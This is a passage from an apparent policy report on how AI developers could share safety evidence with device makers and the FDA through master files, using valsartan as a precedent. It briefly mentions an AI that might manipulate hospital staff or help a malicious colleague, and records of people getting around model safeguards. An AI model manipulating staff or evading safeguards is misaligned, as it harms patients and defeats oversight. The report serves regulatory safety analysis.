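The combination can also be hazardous even when both companies' claims are true. Suppose Fernhill shows that its filters catch two-thirds of a broad collection of dangerous answers. If they also catch two-thirds of the dangerous answers Oxbow's model gives, the failure rate in emergencies falls from 3% to 1%. But the model might fail mainly on vague descriptions, and the filters might fail on the same ones. If the filters catch only a tenth of the model's dangerous answers, the rate falls only to 2.7%. RobotCorp's team listed the same weakness in its own draft,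 because its argument that several protections were enough together assumed that no single failure could defeat them all.

Kelly addresses this by giving combinations and interactions their own modules. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) also has separate modules for the components and for how they combine, and leaves subject experts to verify that the components' contracts are sufficient. For the assistant, the module on interactions would include a shared list of hazards, with the company responsible for each, and tests of the model and filters together. Fernhill would have to write most of it, since only Fernhill has the finished product. Oxbow would at least have to disclose which hazards it was leaving to its customers.

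A reviewer both companies trusted, perhaps the FDA or an auditor who had signed confidentiality agreements with both, could compare the two lists. OpenAI has endorsed two California bills that could make such auditors easier to find, one on infrastructure for independent safety assessments and the other on standards for AI auditors. Endorsing the bills doesn't commit OpenAI to letting an auditor work on a customer's behalf.

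Two companies that each see half of a safety case would probably overlook more hazards than one team that sees all of it. RobotCorp's team had its whole draft case in front of it, but didn't consider whether the AI might manipulate staff or help a malicious colleague until it compared the draft with guidance on untrustworthy human employees.

### Responsibility within the argument

Suppose a patient with a heart attack stays home on the assistant's advice, and investigators trace the mistake to Oxbow's evidence. In the safety case, Oxbow is responsible for the truth of claims 2 and 3 under the stated conditions. Fernhill is responsible for meeting those conditions, for its own claims, and for the conclusion that the assistant is safe.

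Oxbow is at fault if it left out a bad test result, and Fernhill is at fault if the result was accurate but it used the assistant in an untested language. If nobody had stated that the assistant should be used only in tested languages, both safety cases were defective, and so was any review that accepted them. In all of these situations, Fernhill has to withdraw its main claim until someone repairs the argument, because patients are using its assistant.

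### Responsibility under US device law

US device law also focuses on the finished product. Applied Clinical Trials reports that device makers would remain responsible for "independently demonstrating safety and effectiveness". This probably means that Fernhill needs a sufficient case for its own device and may use Oxbow's file as part of it, although a strict reading would rule out evidence borrowed from another company.

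Fernhill could therefore suffer for a false statement it never saw. For devices that go through premarket approval, the law allows the FDA to withdraw approval if the application, including any master file it cites, contained an untrue statement of material fact, even if the applicant didn't know. Oxbow would face consequences too, since knowingly giving a federal agency false information is a crime.

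An injured patient would normally sue under state law, and could try to sue both companies. A component maker is generally liable if the component itself was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into a product and this made the product defective. Courts haven't settled whether an AI model counts as a product. The patient's options also depend on how the device reached the market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked most state claims about the safety of devices with premarket approval, while *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) left much more room for claims about devices cleared through the FDA's less demanding route.

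A patient also couldn't sue simply because Oxbow had misled the FDA. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients accused a consultant of deceiving the agency to get bone screws onto the market, and the Supreme Court held that policing such deception was the FDA's job. If Oxbow's file were false, it would be up to the FDA to act on the deception, and a patient who sued would need to show that the product or the model was defective.

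Fernhill might want to recover its own losses from Oxbow. A letter of authorization wouldn't help much, because it contains no promise to Fernhill that the file's contents are true. Fernhill would need that promise in its contract with Oxbow, along with Oxbow's agreement to pay if the promise proved false.

### Responsibility under a general AI regime

Outside medicine, there may be no approval to withdraw and no agency that has found the file adequate for any use. If Fernhill sold a tutoring assistant instead, it might cite a file that nobody had assessed. Responsibility would then depend on Fernhill's contract with Oxbow and on ordinary liability law.

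The European Union has gone further than the United States in regulating this situation. The AI Act puts the main duties for a high-risk product on its provider, and requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. An EU directive on product liability covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It can make the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the product, without proof of carelessness. A court can order either company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. In a lawsuit, a court could therefore order a supplier to disclose evidence it had kept from Fernhill.

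A general AI regulator that wanted deployers to rely on master files would have to decide how far to excuse a deployer when a file was wrong. Excusing Fernhill whenever it cited a file would give it little reason to look for mismatches, but never excusing it might lead a careful company to refuse any evidence it couldn't read. The regulator could waive penalties only when Fernhill couldn't reasonably have tested a finding and had used it under the conditions stated in the file. That would cover a false statement about the training data, but not a wrong failure rate that Fernhill could have checked with a few hundred test messages.

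## Whether a supplier's changes and defects reach those who rely on the file

Fernhill's safety case applies only to the version of the model in Oxbow's file, so Fernhill needs to know when Oxbow changes the model. It also needs to know when Oxbow discovers a fault in a version that hasn't changed.

Under US drug rules, the holder of a master file must tell its customers in writing when it adds, changes or deletes anything in the file. The duty is weaker for devices, where it comes from an FDA guide and not a regulation. In the guide, the FDA writes that it is "necessary to notify a client" before a change, but it doesn't ask for written notice or specify a penalty for failing to notify.

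Neither the drug rule nor the device guide clearly covers an old fault that the holder has only just discovered. The drug rule requires notice to clients when the file changes, and a newly discovered fault changes the file only once the holder adds it. The device guide says a file may need updating after further testing, but it asks holders to warn clients only about changes to the product or how they make it.

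### The valsartan contamination

Valsartan treats high blood pressure and heart failure. Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical, in Linhai, China, made the active ingredient and sold it to tablet manufacturers. Huahai had a US drug master file and a European certificate of suitability, so a change to its manufacturing process was subject to both systems.

According to *Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical* (2018), an FDA warning letter to the company, Huahai approved a new process in November 2011 to increase yield and lower costs. The process used a solvent whose name the FDA redacted. When that solvent breaks down, it can help form N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), which probably causes cancer in humans. Huahai didn't consider this possibility, or whether it needed new tests to detect unexpected impurities.

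Huahai's own tests showed early signs of a problem. Chemists check a drug for leftover solvents with a chart that shows each substance as a peak. Charts from batches that Huahai made in 2012 to validate the process had at least one unidentified peak in the area where NDMA would probably appear. Huahai told FDA investigators that it had known of such a peak in its valsartan and had dismissed it as noise.

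PharmaCompass' *Valsartan saga* (2018), a trade news report on the FDA's later inspection, says that Huahai amended its master file with the FDA in December 2013 and described the changes as minor. Huahai classified the change as critical in its internal records. The amendment probably covered the change that led to NDMA, but this is not certain because the FDA redacted much of the public inspection report.

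In Europe, EDQM's *Update on detection of nitrosamines in valsartan and validated testing method* (2018) confirms that in 2012 Huahai changed the process its certificate covered. EDQM doesn't explain how the company reported the changes or what its assessors concluded.

On 6 June 2018, a customer complained to Huahai about an unknown peak in a test for leftover solvents, and the peak turned out to be NDMA. *FDA Releases Statement on Valsartan Investigation* describes how the news spread. Prinston Pharmaceutical, a US manufacturer, told the FDA on 19 June that it had stopped making valsartan products because Huahai had found the impurity. The FDA identified four manufacturers that used Huahai's ingredient for the US market and asked them whether they knew about NDMA in their products. It announced the first recalls on 13 July. By the end of August, companies were recalling more than half of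 the valsartan products on the US market.

The danger to each patient was small. The FDA estimated that if 8,000 people had taken the highest dose of the contaminated drug daily for four years, one extra case of cancer might occur among them over their lifetimes.

### Whether the notice failed

There is some evidence that Huahai hid the change, but more that it reported the change properly and everyone missed the hazard. The lesson for AI is therefore only partly to enforce the duty of notice, because stricter enforcement would have achieved little if the change was properly reported and nobody recognized the hazard.

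Huahai seems to have notified the FDA of the change before the contaminated products reached the US market. It amended its file in December 2013, and in July 2018 the FDA believed the products had been on the market for four years, or since about 2014. In its warning letter, the FDA criticized the company for failing to assess the change and investigate complaints, but not for failing to report the change.

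Reviewers who read the amendment might well have missed the danger. Gottlieb and Woodcock wrote that neither regulators nor industry had fully understood how NDMA could form in this process. An inspection wouldn't have found the NDMA either, because inspectors check a company's test records, and companies test for the impurities they expect. In a later statement, quoted in DCAT Value Chain Insights' *FDA Updates Investigation into Sartan Products; Notes Drug Shortages*, the two officials acknowledged that regulators around the world, including the FDA, had not detected the impurity.

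Other findings also suggest that the industry had overlooked this risk. EDQM reported a related impurity, NDEA, in valsartan that Huahai had made by its older process. The FDA later found impurities of the same family in related drugs from several other manufacturers. EMA's *European regulators make recommendations drawing on lessons learnt from presence of nitrosamines* notes that nobody had previously recognized these substances as potential impurities in this class of drug.

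Even if the notice was on time, it was poor, because the word "minor" gave readers less reason to look closely. Redica, a company that tracks FDA inspections, pointed out the mismatch between the two labels, and its reviewer wondered whether the agency had followed up on the reported changes. According to Brennan (2018), in *Third Form 483 Surfaces for China Company at Center of Valsartan Contamination*, the inspectors found that Huahai didn't always carry out a formal risk assessment for critical changes. So even if Huahai had labeled the changes accurately, it might not have analyzed what could go wrong.

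Huahai argued that predicting NDMA would have required going beyond normal industry practice. The FDA disagreed and held the company responsible for finding impurities that its changes created. Citeline's *US FDA Warning Letter Hits Huahai For Failure To Prevent Valsartan Contamination* points out that this contradicts the agency's earlier statements. The two positions are partly compatible, since Huahai could have investigated an unexplained peak without knowing how NDMA forms.

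The regulators' public findings don't make clear what Huahai told its customers about the new process at the time. A customer that knew about the new solvent would have had reason to examine its solvent tests more carefully. One of those tests eventually exposed the problem, so a detailed notice might have led customers to find it sooner.

Huahai handled another defect in a way that could have hidden it from later customers. In September 2016 a customer complained that two batches of a different ingredient contained too much of a probable carcinogen. Huahai took the batches back, reprocessed them and sold them outside the United States. Redica describes returned material, probably from these batches, that went to different customers under a new batch number. It was unclear whether those customers learned the material's history. A change notice wouldn't have helped them, because the problem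 was in particular batches, not in the process described in the file.

### What regulators did about Huahai

Mulero (2018) reported in *EU Suspends Chinese Company From Manufacturing Valsartan Active Substances* that European regulators suspended the certificate in the summer of 2018. EMA later described an inspection, completed that September, which found weaknesses in how Huahai had investigated the impurities. The resulting statement of non-compliance applied only to valsartan. According to RAPS, Italy's medicines agency also found that the company had seen no need for a plan to control the new process's risks.

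The FDA never approves a master file, so it had no certificate to suspend and blocked the goods instead. On 28 September 2018 it placed Huahai on an import alert, which kept out every active ingredient from the site and every medicine that contained one. It also warned that it might withhold approval of new applications that named the company. About three years after the FDA issued its warning letter, GaBI Online's *FDA closes Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical warning letter* (2021) reported that the agency had closed it.

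Under the import alert, the customers kept their approvals but couldn't import the ingredient those approvals relied on unless they had another supplier whose ingredient the FDA would accept. Fernhill could end up in a similar position if Oxbow's model became unavailable.

The FDA also published a laboratory test for NDMA, so other companies and regulators could check drugs for it without seeing Huahai's file. Similarly, if someone found that Oxbow's model forgot early details in long conversations, the FDA could publish a set of test conversations. Other developers could run them, as could device makers whose suppliers hadn't filed anything.

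### When the model changes without the deployer

A drug supplier has to ship its new material, so a customer that hears about a change can keep using its old stock for a while. Oxbow can replace the model on its own computers overnight. Fernhill would have the new version in its product the next morning, without having installed anything.

According to Covington, the FDA asks in question 24 of its discussion paper how device makers could detect and respond to updates by an outside developer, and suggests contractual arrangements and technical controls. Arnold & Porter adds that the FDA is considering a range of rules for changes to a device, from having the maker record the change in its own quality system to requiring the FDA's authorization before the change is made.

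Neither rule works if Oxbow controls the timing, because Fernhill can't get authorization for a change that has already happened or record one it hasn't noticed. For the FDA to apply the stricter rule, Fernhill would need a way to stay on the old version while it tested the new one.

The simplest way for a customer to control when a model changes is version pinning, in which the developer keeps a named version available and the customer decides when to switch. In response to the discussion paper, Innolitics advised device makers to negotiate for pinning and change notices now. Fernhill could pin a model most firmly by downloading it and running it on its own computers, but only if the developer allows it.

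Oxbow might hold a pinned model constant while changing a filter in front of it, so the contract would have to cover everything that affects the answers. A pinned model also keeps its faults, so if Oxbow fixed the problem with long conversations in version 4.2, patients using an assistant on 4.1 would still be exposed to it. Returning to an older version isn't always safe either. Huahai's older process avoided the new solvent, but it produced valsartan containing NDEA.

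### What repeated tests can catch

Fernhill could also watch for unannounced changes, for example by running the nightly test that Innolitics proposed to the FDA. Suppose Fernhill gives the model 500 new emergencies every night, and the model normally fails on 3% of them, or about 15. If Fernhill investigates whenever there are 25 or more failures, chance alone will cause a false alarm on roughly one night in 100.

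If an unannounced change doubled the failure rate to 6%, Fernhill should expect 30 failures. The test would flag the change on the first night about 85% of the time and within two nights about 98% of the time. Some patients would have used the changed model by then, but far fewer than if Fernhill had waited for complaints.

Nightly tests are much worse at catching rare faults. If a change affected only one kind of emergency that makes up one in every 10,000 test messages, the test would include an example about once every 20 nights, and a single failure wouldn't trigger the alarm. Fernhill would need a separate set of tests for each dangerous situation, and it could write them only for situations it had thought of. Huahai's customers had the same difficulty with an impurity that nobody expected.

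A notice from Oxbow would help Fernhill decide what to test. If Oxbow said that it had changed how the model handles questions about drugs, Fernhill could run thousands of conversations about overdoses before switching. Fernhill could also check the notices against the nightly test, because a sudden change in the results without a notice would suggest that Oxbow's reporting had failed.

### Agreeing the tests in advance

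If Fernhill had to ask the FDA about every new version, it might still be waiting for an answer when Oxbow released the next one. A predetermined change control plan could reduce the delay, because the FDA authorizes certain changes and their tests in advance. The founder of Innolitics compared such plans to software development in which "you're getting your tests pre-approved."

Fernhill's plan might allow it to replace one version of Oxbow's model with another only if the finished assistant is retested on all the original benchmarks and meets the same pass marks. The plan might also require a shadow deployment and a way to switch back. If the new version failed any test, Fernhill would stay on the old one or go to the FDA.

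Fernhill doesn't know what Oxbow will change, so it is harder to write a plan for expected changes. The plan would have to define the permitted changes mainly by their results. That may be reasonable for an update that makes the model a little faster, but it is riskier for a completely new model, which could pass every old test and fail in some new way. The plan could therefore exclude new models, or changes to how Oxbow trains them, and send those to the FDA for a new review.

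A plan can also miss defects it doesn't test for. Huahai's new process would have passed any plan without a test for NDMA. Fernhill could reduce this risk by adding a test whenever Oxbow, another customer or a hospital reported a new kind of failure.

### What a workable notice would contain

Current practice for drugs gives little guidance on what customers should learn. Under the FDA template, customers learn only that the file has changed, so Fernhill wouldn't know what to test. The FDA should get more than customers do. For amendments that affect quality, Skoda lists technical updates, a summary of the changes and an assessment of them.

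For an AI model, Oxbow could send the FDA the full technical details, and send Fernhill a shorter notice with:

- the exact old and new versions, and the date of the change
- whether Oxbow changed the model, its filters or its default settings
- results for both versions on the same tests, broken down by type of message
- which findings in the file no longer apply, and under what conditions
- any unexplained results
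- how Oxbow classified the change in its internal records, and why.

The last two items come from the valsartan case, in which Huahai didn't investigate an unexplained peak and used two different labels for the same change. Oxbow has reason to report odd results before it understands them, though it might be tempted to wait. Customers can investigate too, and some will see conversations that Oxbow never tested.

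Different events need different deadlines. The periods below are illustrative, and a regulator would need to adjust them once it knew how long deployers' tests took.

| Event | When Oxbow would send the notice | What Fernhill could do |
|---|---|---|
| Planned new version | 90 days before Fernhill has to switch | Repeat its benchmarks and run a shadow deployment |
| Planned change to a filter or default setting | 30 days before the change | Test the affected kinds of conversation |
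| Urgent fix for a dangerous fault | The same day | Run a short test and add temporary safeguards |
| Dangerous fault in the current version | Within two working days, even if the cause is unknown | Warn hospitals, or send some patients to a nurse |
| Retirement of a version | 12 months before the version stops running | Move to another version or another developer |

The requirement in the row on faults in the current version would close the gap in the drug and device rules and oblige Oxbow to write to customers directly. In the valsartan case, 13 days passed between the complaint to Huahai and Prinston's call to the FDA, and the FDA then had to identify the other manufacturers itself. That delay would be too long for a model that thousands of patients consult each day.

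Developers could reasonably object that they make small changes all the time. If Oxbow sent Fernhill a notice every day, Fernhill would soon stop reading them. Limiting notices to "important" changes would solve that problem, but it would also let Oxbow decide what was important, as Huahai did. A better rule might require a full notice whenever a change moves any test result in the file by more than a set amount. Oxbow would record all other changes in a log that customers and the FDA could check.

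Early notice would also reveal some of Oxbow's product plans. Oxbow could limit the notices to companies with letters of authorization and require them to keep the contents secret. It would still have to either accept that a planned release might leak or keep the old version running longer after announcing the new one.

### When a developer withdraws the file or retires the model

Suppose the FDA has approved Fernhill's application, and Oxbow then stops updating its master file because the work is too much trouble. The approval would stand, since Oxbow could no longer withdraw its authorization, but the device guide includes no requirement that Oxbow keep the file up to date forever. The evidence would still describe version 4.1, and nobody would report later changes.

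A workable rule would let Fernhill keep using the pinned version, as long as Oxbow still reported dangerous faults. Fernhill couldn't use the old file to support a new version or a new use. It would have to find replacement evidence, or show through its own tests that it didn't need any. New customers couldn't cite the file.

Retiring a model is more disruptive, since Fernhill would have permission to sell an assistant that no longer worked. If Fernhill's change control plan covered the replacement model, it could test the new version and switch. Otherwise, it might need another FDA decision before Oxbow retired the old one. Oxbow could help by letting a cloud company run the retired model for regulated customers, although someone would have to pay for this and keep the model secure.

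A regulator might also want to stop a model because of a serious fault. The FDA faced a related choice with losartan, a blood pressure drug in the same class as valsartan. In March 2019 it temporarily allowed some manufacturers to sell losartan with up to 9.82 parts per million of an impurity, about ten times its usual interim limit of 0.96. It expected enough clean losartan to be available in about six months. A patient taking losartan at the higher level for six months would consume only about 7% as much of the impurity as in 70 years at the usual limit, while untreated high blood pressure can cause a stroke.

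The FDA also told patients not to stop taking recalled drugs until they had a replacement. If Oxbow's model had a fault, the equivalent would be to keep the triage assistant running with stricter limits while hospitals arranged an alternative. Whether that was sensible would depend on the fault and on what each hospital could use instead. A hospital that still had nurses answering the phone could switch the assistant off the same day, but one that had closed its phone line might need several weeks to reopen it.

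## Whether developers would file and regulators could review

Change notices and findings can help Fernhill only if Oxbow files and someone at the FDA has time to read the file. The FDA doubts that developers will be eager to file. According to Innolitics, the FDA asks in question 25 of its discussion paper what would make a voluntary master file useful, given developers' "limited incentive to disclose".

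### Why drug suppliers file

No law requires a drug master file, as Johnson points out, but suppliers submit them anyway. The FDA expected 327 files to incur a fee in fiscal 2026, and most files incur no fee.

Suppliers file because it wins them sales. The FDA won't approve a tablet from Drugs Are Us until it knows how the active ingredient is made. Scotty, the supplier, doesn't want to tell Drugs Are Us, so it tells the FDA, and the file becomes part of what Scotty sells. If Scotty refused to file, it would lose the order to a supplier that was willing to. A careless holder can lose customers too. Johnson warns that a missing letter of authorization is a "great way to mess up your customer's review timelines". The FDA aims to act on most standard generic applications within ten months, and a problem with the file can lead to another round of review for the customer.

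The Ada Lovelace Institute attributes much of the FDA's strength to approval gates, where a company must prove its product is safe and effective before it can proceed. Scotty feels this pressure through its customers, who must pass these gates even though Scotty does not.

That pressure is much weaker for AI. The FDA hasn't said it would refuse a device because it knew too little about how the developer trained the model. It cleared UpDoc's product, which Innolitics counts as a generative AI device, about eight months before publishing the master file idea. If Fernhill can get its assistant authorized without a letter from Oxbow, Oxbow loses nothing by declining to write one.

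Many health products also never go through FDA review. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) explains that the FDA doesn't expect an application for some low-risk software that technically counts as a device, and often takes this approach to tools such as medication reminders. Suzanne Levy Friedman, the Honigman lawyer, told MedTech Dive that many companies are keeping to unregulated uses until the FDA clarifies what it wants, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig." As a result, device makers wait for the FDA, and developers see few customers asking for letters.

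### What medical customers are worth to a developer

In the earlier example, 30 of the 3,000 products that use Oxbow's model need FDA authorization. If every customer pays Oxbow $100,000 a year and half of that is profit, the medical customers provide 1% of Oxbow's revenue from these products and $1.5 million a year in profit. On the earlier assumptions, a file for 30 customers takes 2,300 hours, which would cost $460,000 at $200 an hour. The file would pay for itself within a year if Oxbow won or kept ten customers because of it.

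So even a small medical business may justify a file if the paperwork is the only cost. The risk of a leak can matter far more. Suppose the file described training methods that would cost Oxbow $1 billion if a rival obtained them, and the chance of that was 1 in 1,000 each year. The expected loss would be $1 million a year. Even if the file won all 30 customers, Oxbow would be only $40,000 better off in the first year. If the file held test results and known failures but no methods, and a leak would cost $50 million, the expected loss would fall to $50,000 a year with the same chance of a leak.

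These figures are invented, but they suggest that the FDA could attract more developers by asking for less information. Most of what Fernhill needs from Oxbow, such as the known failures and the overlap between training data and medical tests, would be little help to a rival building a model. The calculation leaves out some costs that are hard to estimate, including the legal risk of a misleading file and the time of engineers Oxbow would rather have working on its next model.

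Competition might also encourage developers to disclose or file. Innolitics suggests that developers could make disclosure a selling point by publishing the relevant information in their model cards and leaving device makers to deal with the FDA. If a rival of Oxbow's did this, or filed in confidence, and its customers then had an easier time with reviewers, Oxbow would have a reason to follow. But no developer would lose customers this way until a rival had gone first.

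*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different reward for developers that report safety information to governments. Only they would learn about the risks and remedies that other developers had found. Commercially sensitive details of how a company trains its models would go only to governments. Under this scheme, Oxbow might learn that another company's model also forgets early details in long conversations, and how that company fixed it.

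Several of the paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind, so the idea had some support inside a large developer. But it was designed for severe risks such as cyberattacks, where every developer could be harmed by the others' mistakes. A developer that thinks it is ahead of its rivals may expect to share more than it learns.

The FDA could give developers a stronger inducement to file by reducing the regulatory burden on the customers of those that do. It could ask those customers fewer questions about the model, or let them switch versions under lighter rules as long as the developer reported its changes. Fernhill would then have a reason to ask Oxbow for a letter, and to take its business elsewhere if Oxbow refused. Requiring developers to file would make inducements unnecessary, but it would bring the costs and delays of a compulsory system.

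### How people replied to the FDA

RAPS counted more than 500 comments on the FDA's paper. An earlier request about monitoring AI devices drew just over 100, according to Healthcare Dive. The total is weak evidence of how much support master files have, because the FDA let people choose which questions to answer.

Developers' own views matter most for question 25, but they are hard to separate from those of other commenters. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) describes the commenters as patients, providers and medical technology firms. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce drew on comments from foundation model providers, device makers and health systems, and on a July 2026 meeting of more than 50 leaders from government, industry and health care. A federation that includes both Oxbow and Fernhill has little reason to demand that one of them open its records for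 the other's benefit.

Part of the Chamber's comment could still affect demand for files. The Chamber wants the FDA to decide whether each software function legally counts as a device before assessing its risk, and warns that abrupt lines between risk categories would lead manufacturers to "design around category boundaries rather than around actual risk". If Fernhill could avoid review by redesigning its assistant to give only general information, it would no longer need Oxbow's letter.

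The clearest industry argument against filing predates the paper. In a letter to the FDA, the trade group Consumer Technology Association (2025) argues that training data are not necessarily the best way to judge an AI product's transparency, because they are often proprietary and good data don't guarantee that a model will work for the patients who use it. The association wants the FDA to rely on documents that developers already release, which cover a system's capabilities, known limitations, intended uses and some example results.

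The association is right that training data can't show how well a product works, but the data can show whether a model had already seen the test questions, which could make its results meaningless. Example results chosen by the developer won't reveal this. The public documents also give little detail, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that outsiders had only a limited role in the evaluations companies published.

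Device makers disagree mainly about how much they need the FDA's help. Before the comment period closed, Elad Walach, who runs the imaging company Aidoc, told MedTech Dive that guidance on generative AI would be helpful but not critical. Sharif Vakili of UpDoc praised the paper and feared inconsistent rules if the FDA didn't lead.

The AMA, the largest association of US doctors, called for oversight that matches each device's risk. The provider groups Vaidya describes want the makers of these tools held responsible for them. Their position indirectly supports some way of getting evidence from Oxbow, since Fernhill can hardly answer for a model it knows little about.

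Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. A master file wouldn't address his concern, because ordinary chatbots don't go through FDA review.

### A review budget

Suppose Oxbow's medical customers submit 40 applications over a few years, and FDA reviewers need 400 hours to assess the model in each. That is 16,000 hours, or a year's work for ten people at 1,600 hours each. With a master file, they might spend 400 hours on the file once, then 40 hours on each application to check that the evidence fits the product, for a total of 2,000 hours.

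Experience with drugs supports the general idea. Tsakalozou and colleagues report Skoda's observation that once a file is adequate for one application, assessing it for a different use or product often takes much less time. It is unclear how much time this would save with AI, because a deployer's changes can easily alter a model's safety.

| What reviewers would have to do | Hours |
|---|---|
| Assess the model from scratch in all 40 applications | 16,000 |
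| Review the file once and make a short check of each application | 2,000 |
| Review the file once, make short checks of 20 applications and full assessments of 20 | 9,200 |
| Review the file once and still make a full assessment of every application | 16,400 |
| Review the file for each of four model versions, with a short check of all 40 products each time | 8,000 |

If every new use needs a full assessment, the file saves no time and adds 400 hours of work. Frequent new versions are less damaging, as long as the short checks stay short. The file would save more time if it separated facts that apply to every product, such as the sources of the training data, from results that reviewers must reconsider for each use.

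The FDA would start to save time with the second application, which would bring the total to 480 hours instead of 800. In the earlier example, Oxbow needed 11 customers before a file saved it any work. The agency therefore has more to gain from early files than developers do, so it has good reason to help with them, perhaps by meeting developers before they file and telling them what to leave out.

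However, this comparison may overstate how much time a file saves. It assumes that reviewers would otherwise spend 400 hours studying Oxbow's model, but without a file they have much less to study. They might ask Fernhill some questions it can't answer and spend most of their time on Fernhill's product tests. In that case, a file would give reviewers better evidence but also add to their work.

Someone would have to pay for that work, since RAPS lists no fee for a device master file. At $200 an hour, a 400-hour review would cost $80,000, less than the current drug fee of $109,899. If Oxbow had to pay the drug fee, it would need 12 customers instead of ten to cover its first-year costs. Spreading the $80,000 over 40 applications would add $2,000 to each and wouldn't discourage Oxbow from filing.

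### Who could read the files

According to Kolt and colleagues, a government body that receives developers' safety information needs the ability to keep it secure, the technical skill to understand it, the resources and legal authority to act on it, and enough independence to act impartially. They warn that governments will need a lot of time and talent to build this combination.

No existing body is strong in all the relevant skills and powers. The British and American AI safety institutes, both renamed in 2025, know a good deal about testing advanced models, but neither government set up its institute to approve products.

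| Body | Main expertise | What it could do with Oxbow's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's device centre | Medicine and medical devices | Refuse or delay a device that relies on it |
| EU AI Office | General-purpose models and the AI Act | Demand more documents and act against Oxbow, but not authorize Fernhill's device |
| UK AI Security Institute | Testing advanced models | Repeat or extend Oxbow's tests and advise other authorities |
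| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Measurement standards and model testing | Repeat or extend Oxbow's tests and advise other agencies |

Of the four, only the FDA could make a developer lose a sale because its file was weak. The FDA also has doctors who can tell whether a test emergency resembles a real one. It has less experience with foundation models, and its staff said so in the 2024 meeting about Contrast Llama.

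Kolt and colleagues suggest sending different kinds of information to different agencies. For example, the American institute could check how Oxbow searched its training data for test questions, while the FDA judged whether the medical results suited Fernhill's patients. Oxbow's letter of authorization would have to permit this, and more people would see Oxbow's secrets. The institute would also have to answer in time for the FDA's decision.

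Shared tests could reduce the need for specialists. Innolitics notes that the FDA is considering common benchmarks in place of a separate test set for each company, which would let reviewers compare scores across applications. Reviewers wouldn't have to work out what each new test measured, but they would still need to know whether a developer had trained its model on the benchmark.

If the FDA accepted more uncertainty before authorizing devices in return for closer monitoring afterward, it would have to read the monitoring results for each device as long as it was in use. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, expects the agency to end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates".

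### What developers already show to outsiders

Developers do let some outsiders see what they keep from the public. Kolt and colleagues mention that several promised the British government early or priority access to their models for safety research. These arrangements let developers choose the outsider and negotiate the terms, which they couldn't do with a regulator.

Some of what governments receive becomes public. According to Kolt and colleagues, the British government asked several leading AI companies for details of their safety practices and published them. A developer might accept publication of its procedures but not of its test results or training methods. It might, for example, let an independent evaluator study its internal data and publish the findings, but black out the most informative evidence because it could help rivals.

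Readers of those findings would be in much the same position as Fernhill would be with a master file. They could see the conclusions and know that a competent outsider had examined the evidence, but they couldn't examine the best evidence themselves. They would also have to trust that the evaluator hadn't softened its conclusions to keep its access.

A developer that withholds evidence from the public for fear of helping rivals could still share it with a regulator that can keep it confidential. A developer that opened its records on these terms might therefore be willing to file with the FDA too. The FDA file would need different evidence, though, because an evaluator looking for severe risks would have little reason to ask how Oxbow's model handles a confused patient.

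### A store of secrets worth stealing

A regulator that held files from all the leading developers would attract thieves, who would otherwise have to break into each company separately. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency, a drug regulator, disclosed that hackers had broken into its systems and accessed documents from the application for Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine. Some of the documents appeared online a few weeks later, and the agency said the hackers had altered some of them first.

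If an AI file were stolen, rivals could copy any training methods it described, and anyone could use any account of how people had got around the model's safeguards to do the same. Oxbow could patch the safeguards if it learned of the theft quickly, but rivals would still know the training methods.

The simplest protection is to keep the most valuable material out of the file. Hall Render's version of the FDA's list doesn't include the model's weights, and reviewers wouldn't need most training methods either. If they needed something very sensitive, they could read it at Oxbow's offices or on a computer with no internet connection. Oxbow could give the FDA a digital fingerprint of each document, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the text. The FDA could then check years later that Oxbow was showing it the same evidence.

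These precautions would slow the work. If reviewers had to travel to Oxbow for each application, the 40-hour check might take 60 hours, and 40 applications would need 2,800 hours instead of 2,000, still far less than 16,000. A file with several levels of access would reduce the extra time, because reviewers could consult the test results and known failures at their desks and visit Oxbow only when an application depended on something more sensitive.

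The FDA would also need rules for its own use of AI. The Consumer Technology Association has urged the agency to think broadly about how generative AI could help with its work. A model that could search a long file for inconsistencies would save reviewers time, but if one of Oxbow's competitors hosted that model, Oxbow would have good reason not to file. The FDA could avoid this problem by running a downloaded model on its own machines.
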